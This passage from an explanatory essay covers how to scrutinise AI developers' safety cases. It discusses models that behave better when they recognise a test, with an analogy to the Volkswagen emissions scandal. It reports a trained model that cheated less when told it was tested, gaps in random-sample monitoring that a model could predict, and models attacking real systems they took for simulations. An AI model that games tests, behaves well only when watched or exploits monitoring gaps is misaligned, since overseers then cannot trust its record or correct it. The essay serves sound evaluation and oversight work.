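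By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially different. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. Anthropic had said in a written answer that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning its model writes before answering. When METR asked for details, the company found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. The method therefore caught an apparently honest mistake, but a developer trying to game the review could probably have given a false answer without being caught, since METR had so few ways to check.

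Some premises matter much more than others. In August 2026 Anthropic made its case on misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) in eight claims. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, many of the others depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret. If that claim is true, a lack of detected sabotage is good evidence that there wasn't any, but models that could secretly evade oversight would leave the same clean record even after committing sabotage.

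Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of this case. Claude found the draft largely faithful but said one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Those criticisms are useful because people can check them. Claude's overall approval is worth less, because a secretly misaligned model could also approve the case.

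Putting numbers on an argument's premises makes it easier to inspect, but multiplying those numbers can mislead. Mowshowitz's commentary gives Anthropic's estimates for a well-resourced group creating a biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups.

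Mowshowitz objects that groups would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed. Suppose better AI raised the chances of trying and succeeding to 30% each. With a 20% chance of use, the risk from each group would be 1.8%, nine times the top of the original range. A reviewer should therefore ask what could make several of the estimates wrong at once.

### Systems that behave better when tested

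In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected the official test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Drivers had little reason to complain, because the harm fell on the people who breathed the exhaust.

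Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise tests, but a language model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and its training data includes descriptions of them. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. When given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did so about 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

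Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if this changes what the model does. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote in about 13% of one set of transcripts that it might be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Anthropic's August 2026 report provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. It cheated significantly less on a set of impossible coding tasks when they told it that the tasks were a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often gave that as the reason. Before this training, telling the model about the test made no significant difference to its behaviour. This shows that training can produce a model that behaves well mainly when told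 it is being tested, though the researchers had set out to create an unusually bad one.

Good results from an ordinary model are harder to interpret. In tests after the incident with the fake accounts, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models may have recognised the test. Their low rate of misbehaviour would be good news if it came from better training, but nearly worthless as evidence of safety if they recognised the test.

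Test recognition also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 tests are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is about 10%, not 1%. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested doesn't solve this, because it may recognise tests without mentioning them. METR raised this possibility in 2025, and Anthropic says in the limitations of its August case that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

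Reading a model's reasoning helps less if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. After the doubtful answer in 2025, Anthropic kept discovering cases where it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to its grading process. It estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, the company believes this exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

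The researchers in West Virginia exposed Volkswagen by measuring the cars' emissions in normal use. For AI, a tester can rebuild tests from real tasks, with users' permission and private details removed, or compare a model's behaviour with and without an explicit notice that it is being tested. If the notice cuts misbehaviour from 2% to 0.5%, the developer's other tests probably understate misbehaviour too. If the notice makes no difference, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. The developer therefore also needs to check random samples of what the model does after release.

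Sampling works best when the model can't predict which actions a monitor will check. Suppose a monitor reads a random quarter of a model's actions and recognises half of the harmful ones. It would catch a single harmful action only 12.5% of the time, but at least one of 20 about 93% of the time. If the model took harmful actions only where the monitor never looked, the monitor would catch none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could predict.

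A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's models had instructions describing a simulation, but the systems they attacked were real. A developer may say that the model behaved this way because it thought nothing was at stake. Before accepting this defence, a checker should ask how often the model mistakes real systems for simulated ones.
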